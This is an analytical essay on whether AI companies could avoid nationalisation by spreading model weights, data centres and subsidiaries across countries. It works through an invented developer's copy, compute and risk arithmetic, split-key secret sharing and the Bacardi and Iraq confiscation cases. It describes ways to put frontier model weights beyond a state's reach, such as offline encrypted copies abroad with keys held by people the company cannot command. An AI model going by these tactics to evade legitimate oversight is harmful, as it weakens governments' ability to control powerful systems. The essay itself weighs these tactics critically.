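# Whether AI Developers Could Escape Nationalisation by Spreading Their Infrastructure Across Countries

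## The claim, and what a government would have to take

Nationalisation is the compulsory transfer of a company's ownership, or of its assets, to the state. Governments have nationalised railways, mines, oil fields and banks, sometimes paying a fair price and sometimes paying nothing. Some in the United States now propose nationalising frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Ackerman (2026) openly called for this at the end of October in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligent AI, though The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (June 2026) interprets that wording as a sign of contingency planning rather than an immediate plan.

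An AI company with reason to fear a takeover might keep copies of its models, along with data centres, staff and subsidiaries, in several countries, hoping that no single government could seize the whole company. The idea is appealing because software, unlike an oil field, can be copied by anyone with access to it. Whether this works depends on which parts of the company the government needs, where those parts are, and who can give orders to the people holding them.

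### Where the idea comes from

The idea goes back at least to a short exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum on 30 August 2021. Two days earlier, Zach Stein-Perlman had posted an essay there, *The Governance Problem and the "Pretty Good" X-Risk*, about who would control a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) and what they would do with it. He expected a state or group of states to control it. A reader with the username MaxRa wondered whether big technology companies could stay in charge, and listed a few ways they might, labelled as random first thoughts. A company might negotiate with different countries over where to put its headquarters. It might "diversify" across nations and continents and play them off against each other. Or it might release only narrow products that nobody would think urgent to nationalise, while building enough ability in-house to resist.

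Stein-Perlman replied that states can generally seize property in their territory, so a company that wanted autonomy would have to get the government to bind itself by law. He could not imagine the United States or China agreeing to that. He thought an American company might make a deal with another government and move its hardware there before the US government recognized AI's value or had time to respond, but he called this radical and doubted that even this would guarantee autonomy. He wrote that he did not understand the suggestion about diversifying, and that the US and Chinese governments would not be distracted once they saw what AI meant for national security.

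This is weak support for the claim. MaxRa wrote nothing about duplicated models or foreign data centres and did not say that the plan would succeed, and Stein-Perlman has since marked his essay as no longer endorsed. The strong version, in which a company puts itself beyond the reach of any one government by spreading its infrastructure, adds details that the original hint lacked, and a published defence of it is hard to find. Writers on related questions mostly doubt that evasion would work. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a March 2025 post about artificial general intelligence, grants that American companies could try to evade control in many ways but calls most of them foolish. It argues that a company could escape the government with jurisdiction over its staff and leaders only if its AI improved too fast for that government to act. Redwood Research's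 *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* reaches a similar conclusion about outright relocation.

These arguments are informal, and none of them covers a company that keeps duplicates abroad without leaving its home country. Such a company could have put the duplicates there for ordinary commercial reasons, years before any dispute.

### Taking, borrowing and steering

Requisition is one of the gentler alternatives to nationalisation. It is the compulsory taking or use of particular property, usually in an emergency and for payment. In the Second World War the British government took over ocean liners as troopships and later gave them back, while the shipping lines remained private companies. A government might similarly requisition a frontier developer's data centre for six months, while the company kept its staff and brand and its shareholders kept their shares.

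Soft nationalisation, which is looser still, is growing state control through contracts, rules, vetoes or minority shares, without a full transfer of ownership. The best-known account is Cheng and Katzke's *Soft Nationalization* (2024). They were arguing against Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction that the US government would gather all frontier research into a "Manhattan Project for AI". They thought this unlikely because American policymakers would fear losing the country's technical lead if they removed competition. They also thought AI work would be hard to separate from such large companies because it was entangled with the rest of their business. And they thought the government could get most of what it wanted more easily by adding controls one at a time as its worries about security grew.

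They listed thirteen sets of levers, each running from light to heavy. In the set on shareholdings, the lightest is a minority stake of perhaps 10 to 25%. A "golden share", which carries a veto over major decisions, gives the government more influence, and a majority holding like the one it took in General Motors in 2009 gives it effective control. The heaviest is a complete buy-out, for which they cite the railway company Conrail in 1976 as a precedent. The set on management runs from government advisers to the direct appointment of executives.

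Two years on, the direction of their forecast looks right. The Cairo Review judged in June 2026 that soft nationalisation was already under way in the United States and that formal nationalisation was not close. An executive order that month rejected a licensing regime and set up a voluntary 30-day channel for developers to give the government access to new models before release. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had threatened to cut Anthropic off from defence contracts in a dispute over how the military could use its models. Government shareholding, once theoretical, is now openly discussed. The US government took 9.9% of Intel in August 2025. In June 2026 President Trump named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as companies in which the government might take equity, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI And xAI* (2026). In July, Moon (2026), in *OpenAI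 reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a 5% stake in each leading company. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* reported that Trump said in November 2026 that it was probably not too late to take a stake in Nvidia as well. The only one of these stakes that the government is known to have taken is in Intel, a chipmaker.

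The forecast has come true in a less orderly way than a list of levers might suggest. The Cairo Review describes agencies, cloud providers and the White House improvising from one crisis to the next, with no settled answer to who may hold back a model. It is also unclear how much the term explains. A reader of Cheng and Katzke's post objected that government contracts and some kinds of oversight are ordinary dealings between state and industry, and the reply conceded that the label fits many of the levers badly. A voluntary testing scheme, for example, is a weak case of any kind of nationalisation, whereas a government seat on the board would be a strong one.

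Someone replying on the project's behalf, in the discussion under another copy of *Soft nationalization*, said an early finding was that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it. This matters for the case for spreading out because foreign data centres may protect a company from having its property seized at home, but they do very little against a veto, a board seat or a condition in a contract. Those act on the parent company, whose decisions apply at every site.

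### The parts of a frontier developer

A frontier developer is made up of different kinds of things in different places. Anthropic is a convenient example because it has just had to describe itself to investors.

Of a developer's assets, the model weights, which are the numbers learned in training, fit the claim best. They are a file stored at the data centres that run the model, so a developer that serves customers from several countries may already have copies in each. Copying the file takes only a network connection or a case of drives, and the original stays where it was. The main obstacle is legal. Export controls, which forbid sending listed goods, software or technology abroad without a licence, can make the transfer a crime even when it is technically trivial.

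Having the weights is necessary but not sufficient, though, because a model also needs hardware to run on. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) makes this point about countries that might keep copies of openly published models as insurance against losing access to American AI, and it applies equally to companies. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open model Kimi K3, recommends running it on linked groups of 64 or more accelerators, the specialised chips that AI models need.

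Training code and data are files too. Whoever holds the weights can run the current model, but would need the code, the data and the records of past experiments to build the next one. These are harder to move in a usable form than the weights. The data may be much bulkier, parts of it may be subject to contracts, and the code usually depends on a particular arrangement of machines and on people who know its quirks.

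Compute, meaning the chips together with their power supply and networks, is the hardest to move, because data centres are buildings that depend on a grid connection. Spreading it across borders also exposes it to foreign wars. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes data centres as costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable, and gives the example of Iranian drones damaging three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East on 1 March 2026.

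Much of this compute also belongs to other companies. Anthropic rents from cloud companies, and Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* puts its commitments over the next seven to ten years at at least $110 billion to Amazon, about $114.5 billion to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Under large portions of these agreements, Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* repeats a New York Times tally of as much as $807 billion over the coming decade, which includes chips, data centres and deals that are still conditional. A government that took over Anthropic would therefore acquire leases and contracts, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft would keep the buildings. All three are American companies, so the servers Anthropic rents in other countries may still have American owners.

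In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often that happens. They cite an estimate that the United States has about 54% of the world's compute capacity on its own soil. They catalogued 775 existing or planned data centre projects in 123 other countries and looked up who operated each one. American companies ran only 18% of the projects, but those projects accounted for 48% of the total investment. Among projects described as being for AI, the American share of investment was 56%. Chinese companies accounted for 5% of all investment.

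These numbers are rough. The team stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, used investment as a stand-in for computing power, and could not identify the operators of projects worth 36% of the total. Some of those projects may be American, which would raise the American share, but projects in China are probably under-reported, and counting them fully would lower it. Even so, a developer that wants serious computing power outside the United States, from a supplier with no American parent, has far fewer options than a map of data centres would suggest. Canada shows the same pattern as a host country. It has committed $2 billion to sovereign AI infrastructure, but an article in Just Security points out that American cloud providers subject to American law operate key facilities.

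Staff pose a different problem because they can't be copied. One researcher can move with a visa and a plane ticket, but several thousand people with mortgages and children at school would move slowly and visibly, if at all. A state can stop people at the border, and Cheng and Katzke's list of levers includes travel restrictions on AI researchers. The most extreme lever involving staff is making them work for the government, which would amount to conscription and which Cheng and Katzke call unprecedented. Employees have some protection that data centres lack, because a government can make people turn up more easily than it can make them do good research.

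According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, the parent company is a Delaware corporation with its head office in San Francisco. Its home state, meaning the country where the parent is incorporated and has its leadership, is therefore the United States, however many host states have its offices or data centres. A share in the company is a legal right under Delaware law, wherever the shareholder lives. Because the parent owns the subsidiaries, a government that took the parent's shares could appoint the people who direct the whole group, whereas taking a data centre would give it only that data centre.

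The right to control Anthropic is unusually concentrated. Its seven founders decide by majority how to vote a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on key corporate matters, and an independent body elects most of the board. A government that wanted to control Anthropic through the company's existing governance rules would need to deal with both the share and the independent body.

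The last items are money and customers, which a plan drawn up by engineers might well overlook. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus* reports that the company had $112.4 billion in cash and cash equivalents at the end of June 2026. Cash can cross borders in seconds if the banks at both ends are willing, but a bank that wants to keep doing business in the United States has good reason to obey an American freezing order. A company cannot move its customers abroad. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, each spent at least $100,000 in a year. If Washington forbade them to buy from a runaway foreign branch, most would presumably stop.

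### What "immune" could mean

People who say a company would be immune from nationalisation may have different outcomes in mind, and how much each part listed above matters depends on the outcome.

The weakest version of the claim is that a complete set of weights survives somewhere outside the government's territory, and the government cannot destroy or recover it by force. Spreading infrastructure across countries works well for this, because a single offline drive in a safe may be enough.

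The claim that the company would keep operating outside the state's control is much more demanding, because a stored copy of the model is not enough for that. The surviving part of the company would need chips to run the model, money to pay for the chips, customers to supply the money, engineers to keep the service running, and managers whom the government cannot command. To remain a frontier developer, it would also need the means to train a successor, since a model that leads the field today will not do so for long.

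The third possible meaning is that the state gains nothing useful, because it seizes only an empty building or a model that none of the remaining staff can maintain. Spreading infrastructure across countries contributes little here. Copies of a model are identical, so the one in California is as useful to the government as the one in Europe is to the company. To deny the government a usable model, the company would have to delete the home copy or its staff would have to walk out, and either could happen without any foreign sites.

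How much copies abroad hinder a government depends on its aim. A government that wants a model for its own use needs a working copy and people to run it, and may not care much what survives abroad. A government that fears the model and wants it off the market has to shut down every copy, so each extra one makes its task harder.

Spreading infrastructure across countries also exposes a developer to more governments, because each new site puts a valuable asset within reach of another country's police and emergency laws. Keeping full copies of a model in four countries makes it harder for any one government to take everything, but it also raises the number of governments that could take a complete model from one to four.

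### Two kinds of jurisdiction

Stein-Perlman's 2021 reply was about property in a state's territory, but states can also reach property through its owner. Suppose a divorcing couple in Chicago own a car, parked outside their house, and a savings account in Lisbon. The judge can send a sheriff to take the car under territorial jurisdiction, the state's power over things and events inside its borders. The sheriff cannot take the savings from a Portuguese bank. But because the husband lives in Chicago, the judge can order him to bring the money home and jail him for contempt if he refuses. This is personal jurisdiction, a court's power over a person or company, and it can include orders about things held abroad.

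A developer with foreign data centres would have the same problem as the husband. The government cannot raid the data centres, but it can order the chief executive in San Francisco to transfer the weights, shut down the sites or hand over the passwords, and it can punish her if she refuses.

International law has a similar pair of principles, which Richardson and colleagues apply to data centres. Under the territorial principle, a state may claim authority over what happens on its soil or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it may claim authority over its own nationals, including companies, even for what they do abroad. Several governments can therefore have overlapping claims on one data centre: the country where it stands, the country where its operator is headquartered, and the country whose citizens' data it stores. The paper adds that a claim does not by itself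 give a state control, because whether an order has any effect depends on the state's means of enforcement, the company's willingness to cooperate, and agreements between governments.

So a list of places cannot settle whether a spread-out company is safe. Four questions get closer, and they apply as well to a confiscated distillery as to an AI model:

1. What could the government reach?
2. By what power could it reach it: force on its own territory, an order to a person or company, or a hold on suppliers and banks?
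3. What survived elsewhere, and was it a going concern or only a remnant?
4. Who controlled what survived?

The fourth is the most serious problem for the claim. Suppose the savings in Lisbon belong to the husband's brother, who lives there and takes no instructions from Chicago. Because the savings are not the husband's, they are safe from the judge, but the husband can no longer spend them. A developer faces the same choice. While its executives can command every site, which lawyers call common control, a government with power over the executives can try to command every site through them. If the company sets up a foreign branch that will ignore such orders, the branch may well outlast a takeover, but the company can no longer tell it what to do.

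## A worked example: one model copied to three countries

Larkfield is an invented developer with its head office in California. Its whole business depends on one model, and it keeps copies of the weights in data centres in Oregon, Ireland and Japan. Its executives hope to carry on from the other two sites if the US government takes over the one in Oregon. Simple arithmetic gives a fair idea of how realistic that is.

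### Copying the file

Larkfield's model has one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. This size is realistic, as Tech.eu's *Mistral unveils le Chonk, says "significantly outperforms" any open-weight models* (2026) gives the same figure for Mistral Large 4, which the French developer Mistral previewed on 6 October 2026. Mistral lists it as an open-weight model, meaning anyone may download the weights. The leading American developers generally keep the sizes of their best models secret.

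At one byte per parameter, the weights take up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A connection carrying 10 gigabits a second transfers them in 800 seconds, or about 14 minutes with some network overhead. A connection ten times as fast takes less than a minute and a half. Some developers store two bytes per parameter, which doubles these times, but either version fits on a drive the size of a matchbox.

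If Larkfield wants its engineers in Ireland to continue training the model, they need a larger file. During training, the software keeps several extra numbers for each parameter, such as running averages of recent adjustments, so a full snapshot can take 12 to 16 bytes per parameter. A snapshot of up to 16 terabytes would still take only about three and a half hours to send over the same connection.

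OpenAI has delivered a leading model by hand. Joshua Keating reported in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that an OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, in May 2025, carrying the weights of the company's o3 model in locked metal briefcases. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that August that o3 was running on its Venado supercomputer, on a classified network, and OpenAI confirms that it deployed its reasoning models there. The laboratory's statement doesn't mention how the weights arrived, so the account of the briefcases relies on Keating's reporting. OpenAI has not published o3's size, so the number of drives needed to carry it is unknown.

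Even so, the episode shows that a company can install a frontier model at an isolated site without sending it over a network. It also gave a government laboratory a working copy of a leading American model without any seizure. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that governments should want this, because a state that holds the weights no longer depends on the developer's usage policy, its finances or its staff's security clearances. The preprint is one author's strongly argued case, but this part seems right, and it also applies to subsidiaries. Once the Irish branch has the weights and the chips to run them, it no longer depends on the parent company in California.

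### Running the copy

To run the model, Larkfield needs enough accelerators to hold all of it in fast memory. The closest published figures are for Large 4's predecessor, Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters. Mistral says Large 3 can run at one byte per parameter on a single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. vLLM is software for running models, and its guide *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512* gives the same configuration. The guide also lists a second option, which uses four newer B200 chips to run a version compressed to about half a byte per parameter, with slightly worse results on images.

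An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128. Larkfield's terabyte of weights would fit, but with only 128 gigabytes left for the temporary data that each conversation produces, the company would want either two servers or a compressed copy on one. A server of this kind costs a few hundred thousand dollars and draws about ten kilowatts. Some models need more. Moonshot recommends 64 accelerators for Kimi K3, which would fill eight such servers. But a mid-sized firm in almost any country could run Larkfield's model for a single user or a small office.

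Serving the public takes far more. Suppose ten million people use the model each day and it writes 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each of them. That is 100 billion tokens a day, or about 1.2 million a second. If a server can write 5,000 tokens a second while handling many conversations at once, Larkfield needs about 230 servers for the average load and about 700 servers, or 5,600 chips, for busy hours with three times that load. The assumptions are round numbers, and customers who leave the model working on long programming jobs would raise the total considerably.

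These chips also have to be at the sites that remain. If each of Larkfield's three sites has a capacity of 100 and runs at 80%, losing Oregon leaves a capacity of 200 for a load of 240. To avoid turning customers away, the company must keep all three sites at or below two-thirds of capacity to survive the loss of any one, and at or below one-third to survive the loss of two. Idle accelerators are expensive, while a third copy of the weights costs almost nothing by comparison. A developer that is short of chips, as most are, will be tempted to use the idle ones.

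### Training the next model

The surviving sites would need still more to stay at the frontier. A frontier training run takes hundreds of thousands of GPUs (the most common kind of accelerator) working for months and costs billions of dollars, according to *The classified frontier*, an April 2026 essay in the newsletter Exponential View. Gerke reports in *Large 4* that Mistral says it trained the model on only 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs.

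If each chip needs one to two kilowatts including cooling, 3,800 chips draw about 4 to 8 megawatts, which a large industrial estate might supply, while 300,000 chips draw 300 to 600 megawatts, the output of a fair-sized power station. Larkfield could plausibly keep a spare 3,800-chip site in Ireland or Japan, but a spare 300,000-chip site would mean duplicating most of the company.

Whether the smaller site would be enough depends partly on how much computing power a leading model needs. Grogan thinks scale matters far less than it did. He cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose R1 model matched OpenAI's o1 in reasoning in January 2025 at a reported training cost of under $6 million. He also notes that OpenAI used less computing power for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text. If he is right, a branch with a few thousand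 chips and good engineers could stay competitive.

His evidence is weaker than it looks. DeepSeek's figure covers only the final training run of the underlying model, not the earlier research and failed experiments. OpenAI's saving on pre-training does not show that it used less computing power overall, because later stages of training and lengthy reasoning before an answer also need chips. Grogan himself says that some of the work has moved to these later steps. Mistral's result also suggests that scale still matters. Gerke notes that stronger models from OpenAI and Anthropic do much better than Large 4 in software development, and that Mistral compares it with other open-weight models instead. On this evidence, 3,800 chips can produce a good model, but probably not the best one.

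A branch would also be short of money. Mistral charges $2.10 per million tokens that Large 4 writes. At that price, Larkfield's 100 billion tokens a day would earn $210,000, or about $77 million a year, plus whatever it charged for reading customers' text. Even if a branch kept all ten million users and had no other expenses, it would need decades of this revenue to pay for one training run costing billions. It could charge more while its model was clearly better than the free alternatives, but that advantage would not last long.

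### Why a stored model loses value

The weights on the Irish drive do not decay, but the model loses value over time. Its training data stops at a fixed point, so it gradually becomes out of date. The greater commercial problem is that rivals release better models. A customer who would have paid a high price for Larkfield's model in January may have a free equivalent by the summer.

*The classified frontier* argues that frontier weights are hard to create but easy to spread. Its author estimates that a model he or she could already download to a laptop would have been at the frontier six months earlier. Gerke's comparison suggests that the best open-weight models still trail in some kinds of work, but models can improve very fast. By Mistral's own figures, Large 4 completed 59.9% of the tasks in AutomationBench, a test of multi-step work that a model must do largely on its own, up from 6.3%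 for the previous model. Gerke cautions that independent tests have yet to confirm the jump.

Rivals can also catch up with a model by using it. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one, which requires only an ordinary customer's access, not the weights. According to *The classified frontier*, Anthropic caught DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, collecting more than 16 million conversations with its Claude models to do this. If Larkfield's surviving branch sells access to its model to fund itself, rivals could distil that model too.

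When the Los Alamos copy of o3 arrived in May 2025, o3 was OpenAI's leading reasoning model. By the time the laboratory announced on 28 August that it was running, OpenAI had released GPT-5. The scientists did not seem to mind. Demand was overwhelming from the start, and Vox quotes the laboratory's head of high-performance computing on how quickly people came to depend on the system. An old model can stay useful for years to someone who needs a particular job done, but it loses its value much sooner for a company that sells access to the best model available.

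Larkfield therefore has to keep updating its foreign copies. If it releases a new model every four months but updates the Japanese site only once a year, the backup may be three versions behind when it is needed. Export controls could also block further updates. The Irish and Japanese sites would keep their existing copies, but those would lose value from then on.

### How much safety a third copy adds

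Engineers keep several copies of important files because separate accidents rarely happen together. Let *p* be the probability that Larkfield loses any one site over some period, whether to a seizure, a fire or a war. If the risks are independent, meaning that the loss of one site makes the loss of another no more likely, then the probability of losing all *n* sites is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

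P(all lost) = *p*ⁿ

With *p* = 0.2 and three sites, the chance of losing all three copies is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%. Each additional copy divides the risk by five. The claim that a developer can escape nationalisation by spreading out relies on this intuition, which is sound for fires.

Larkfield's sites are under common control, however, so one order to its chief executive could take or delete every copy. Let *q* be the probability that such an order succeeds. If the order succeeds, the company loses everything, however many copies it has. If it does not, which has probability 1 − *q*, the company loses everything only if it loses each site separately. Adding the two cases gives:

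P(all lost) = *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*ⁿ

With *q* = 0.1 and the same three sites, the risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 = 0.1072, or 10.7%. That is about thirteen times the first answer, and adding more sites barely reduces the risk.

| Copies | Independent risks only | With a 10% chance that one order reaches every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 28% |
| 2 | 4% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.7% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 10.1% |
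| 10 | under 0.0001% | 10.0% |

The second copy halves the risk, but the fourth reduces it by only about half a percentage point. Adding copies can't bring the risk below 10%, because *q* does not depend on *n*. If Larkfield instead halves *q* to 5% and keeps its three sites, the risk falls to 5.8%.

The numbers are illustrative. Nobody has a record of seized AI developers from which to estimate *p* or *q*, and *q* might be anything from close to zero to close to one, depending on the government and on how the company is set up. If the company's executives can log in to every site, 10% may be far too low once the home government is determined to act. The formula also treats every site as equally exposed, although the US government could take a site in Oregon more easily than one in Japan. Even without these simplifications, the risk of losing every site cannot be lower than the risk of a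 single event that reaches them all.

An order to the chief executive is only one such event. If Larkfield rents all three sites from the same American cloud company, an order to that company could have the same effect. So could an agreement between the American, Irish and Japanese governments, or a deletion command that a disgruntled administrator sends to every site at once. A sensible company would look for these shared weaknesses before paying for a fourth data centre.

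### Splitting the key

Larkfield can lower *q* by ensuring that nobody in California can carry out the order. One way is to encrypt the foreign copies and divide the key, a short string of digits, among people in different countries. The encrypted file is useless without the key, and no holder has enough of it to unlock the weights alone.

The usual method is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7 and Larkfield wants any two of three holders to be able to recover it. It draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each holder one point on the line. The holder in Dublin gets (1, 10), the one in Tokyo gets (2, 13) and the one in Zurich gets (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and find the key where it crosses the axis. A holder with only one point learns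 nothing about the key, because lines through that point cross the axis at every possible height. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, and they replace the line with a curve when they require more than two holders.

The messaging company Telegram says it uses split keys to protect its users' chats from any single government. With a split key, Larkfield's chief executive can no longer hand over the weights when ordered to, because she does not have the key and cannot rebuild it. A California court can still order her to tell the holders to cooperate, and if they are Larkfield employees, she or a government-appointed successor can threaten to dismiss them. The arrangement protects the copy only if at least two of the three holders are legally and practically free to refuse.

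Splitting the key also makes ordinary work slower. Combining the pieces takes a computer a fraction of a second, but getting two people in different time zones to check and approve a request may take hours. Larkfield would need their approval whenever it restarted a locked system, replaced the key or moved the weights to new machines. It could avoid this by leaving the key in the memory of the running servers, but then anyone who seized those servers while they were switched on might extract the key, or the weights themselves, since a model has to be unlocked to do any work. Cryptographers have techniques for computing on data that no single machine can read, but these are far too slow to run a trillion-parameter model for paying customers. Split keys therefore suit a backup in storage much better than a live service.

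The holders may also fail Larkfield when it needs them. If each of the three has a 20% chance of being unreachable, unwilling or under orders to refuse, the chance that at least two are unavailable at the same time is 10.4%, which happens to be close to the 10% risk Larkfield was trying to remove. Requiring only one holder would cut the chance of a lockout to 0.8%, but then any one of them could open the file alone, and so could any government able to force one of them. Requiring all three would raise that chance to almost 49%. And if the home government wants to take the model off the market, a lockout would serve that aim.

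Mistral has taken a much more radical approach by publishing its weights. Once thousands of people have downloaded Large 4, a government can't recall it by giving the company an order, and *q* for the survival of the file is close to zero. Mistral can still sell a convenient service, but it can no longer decide who runs the model or charge everyone who does. Larkfield could also publish its weights as soon as it feared a takeover. The model would survive, but the company would have given away its most valuable asset.

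### The security case for fewer copies

Each extra copy helps protect Larkfield from losing its model but also gives thieves another place to steal it from. If spies or criminals have an independent 5% chance of copying the weights from each site, the risk of theft rises from 5% with one site to 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, with three, because the thieves need to succeed only once. The company may not notice the theft, because copying the weights leaves the original in place.

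The best-known study of this problem is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and his colleagues wrote for RAND, an American research institute, in 2024. It lists 38 ways attackers might get at a developer's weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the machines. It also describes five levels of security, the lowest meant to stop amateurs and the highest meant to withstand the most capable states. Its main recommendations include gathering all copies of the weights on a limited number of closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. A company that follows this advice will be reluctant to open a site in a third country with its own administrators, guards and maintenance contractors.

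Anthropic moved in the same direction in May 2025, when it introduced stricter safeguards. It said that it had begun limiting the rate at which data could leave the systems that hold its weights, and that access to the weights required a second person's approval. Limits on outgoing traffic help because the file is so large. At 10 gigabits a second, a thief could remove a terabyte in under 14 minutes, but at 10 megabits a second it would take more than nine days, which gives the security team time to notice. The same limit would stop Larkfield from sending each new model to Ireland in a quarter of an hour. It would have to open a faster channel, which an attacker could try to use, or send drives under guard, as OpenAI did for Los Alamos.

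One objection is that such caution achieves little, because rivals will soon catch up anyway. *The classified frontier* goes further, arguing that containment is no longer feasible because anyone who can query a model often enough can train another on its answers. But it also reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of security flaws across every major operating system and browser. With a model like that, even a few months' delay could matter, because it could give software makers time to repair the flaws before other people had the same tool.

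Larkfield's best compromise is probably to run the model at one or two well-guarded sites and keep a single encrypted copy offline abroad, with the key split among people it cannot command. That copy would be hard to steal and might well survive a takeover. But on the day of the seizure it would have no chips, engineers or customers, and rivals would catch up further with each month the company spent finding them.

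## Bacardi and Rumasa: taking the factories and taking the shares

Bacardi had far more abroad than Larkfield, which had a single offline copy. When Cuba took over its business in October 1960, the rum maker already had working distilleries in other countries. The family kept those going and built a far bigger company than the one it had lost. In 1983 Spain took over Rumasa, another family business with companies at home and abroad, and gained control of foreign subsidiaries too. The outcomes differed mainly because Cuba took a company's property while Spain took a company's shares, though compensation and politics also played a part.

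### Cuba takes the distillery

Bacardi began in Santiago de Cuba in 1862 and opened a bottling operation in Spain in 1910. By 1960 it had operations in five other countries, according to Fortune (2014), though the company's 150th-anniversary history (Bacardi, 2012) names only four markets: the United States, Mexico, Puerto Rico and the Bahamas. Bacardi did not make rum in all four at the time. Cocktail Wonk's *Bacardi Rum Distilleries Around the World*, a rum writer's list that may be incomplete, dates distilling in Mexico to 1931, the Puerto Rican distillery to 1958 and the Bahamian one to 1966.

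Bacardi's foreign plants served foreign customers, but the company also moved assets abroad because it feared the Cuban government. Bacardi says Fulgencio Batista's government threatened it in the 1940s and 1950s and once nationalised it for a single day. Executives responded by sending the company's intellectual property, secret formula and special yeast strain out of Cuba. They had done so before Fidel Castro's revolutionaries overthrew Batista in 1959.

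On 13 October 1960 the new government approved Law 890, under which it seized nearly 400 Cuban-owned companies. The next day army officers went to Bacardi's sales office in Havana with a one-page document claiming the company. The headquarters and distillery were in Santiago, at the other end of the island, so the officers had to catch a flight. Bacardi says the mistake gave its staff a day to destroy the yeast. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bacardi, and its yeast, await a return to Cuba* (2011), which draws on Tom Gjelten's history of the family, Daniel Bacardi had planned this and his most loyal staff carried it out. On 15 October officials reached Santiago and made the executives sign away the company's Cuban assets.

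Cuba therefore gained a distillery but not the yeast, which was still alive in Puerto Rico and Mexico. One of Bacardi's master blenders told the Los Angeles Times that the yeast was the company's biggest asset. He may have been exaggerating, since he had good reason to romanticise his company's ingredients. Cuba made rum without the yeast. Brauwelt, a brewing trade magazine, reports that production soon resumed in the old distillery and that the government even called the rum Bacardi.

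### The exiled company in court

The family still needed a legal right to run what remained. Compañía Ron Bacardi was a Cuban corporation, and Law 890 purported to end its existence as a private company. Its directors met in Miami on 25 November 1960 and decided to continue the business. The following February, shareholders met in New York, with 68,064 of the 70,000 voting shares represented, and unanimously approved the decision. The company opened an office in New York and sued the Bank of Nova Scotia to settle its right to money and securities it had deposited with the bank. The bank challenged its capacity to sue, arguing that Cuban law decided whether a Cuban corporation still existed.

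In *Compania Ron Bacardi, SA v. Bank of Nova Scotia* (1961), Judge Palmieri of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York rejected the challenge. He held that American policy was against giving Cuba's decree any effect on property outside Cuba. He added that, in such extraordinary circumstances, the directors and the large majority of the shareholders must have had the power to continue the business from a new seat. He also noted that Cuba had neither promised nor offered any compensation.

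Politics strongly influenced his decision. He issued it on 21 April 1961, days after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion, a US-backed attempt by Cuban exiles to overthrow Castro. He cited a State Department publication on Cuba, released that month, as evidence of national policy, and wrote that the court could still adjust the parties' rights if official policy changed before the lawsuit ended.

Bacardi's directors could also meet in Miami, beyond the reach of Cuban police and courts, so Cuba could not force them to hand over the Mexican and Puerto Rican plants. The US government welcomed them, and they had access to the American market. By the company's account, Bacardi became the best-selling premium spirit in the United States within about twenty years, and the best-selling spirit in the world soon afterwards.

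### Where a confiscation stops

A later New York case sets out the general rule more fully. King Faisal II of Iraq died in the revolution of 14 July 1958, and five days later the new republic ordered that all his dynasty's property be confiscated. Faisal had $55,925 and 4,008 shares in a Canadian investment fund at the Irving Trust Company in New York. Iraq sued for the balance and the proceeds from the sale of the shares.

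Iraq lost *Republic of Iraq v. First National City Bank* (1965) in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. Judge Friendly explained that the outcome of such a case depended on where the property was when the foreign government tried to take it. Under the act of state doctrine, American courts generally refuse to examine a government's taking of property on its own territory, so Bacardi could not expect an American judge to give back the distillery in Santiago. When the property is in the United States, the courts give effect to the foreign decree only if it is consistent with American law and policy, and Friendly found that confiscation was not. Syfert's *Repub. Of Iraq v. First Nat'l City Bank*, an automated index of citations, lists American courts still relying on the decision in 2018.

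A bank balance has no obvious location, so Friendly asked who could force the bank to pay. On the evidence, only an American court could, and he therefore held that the money was in the United States. He left open whether the answer would change if Irving Trust had an office in Iraq or was answerable to Iraqi courts. When a company like Larkfield rents computing power, its contract for time on a server in Dublin is more like a bank balance than like the server itself, which is clearly in Ireland. If the cloud company is American, an American court can force it to perform the contract or to stop performing it.

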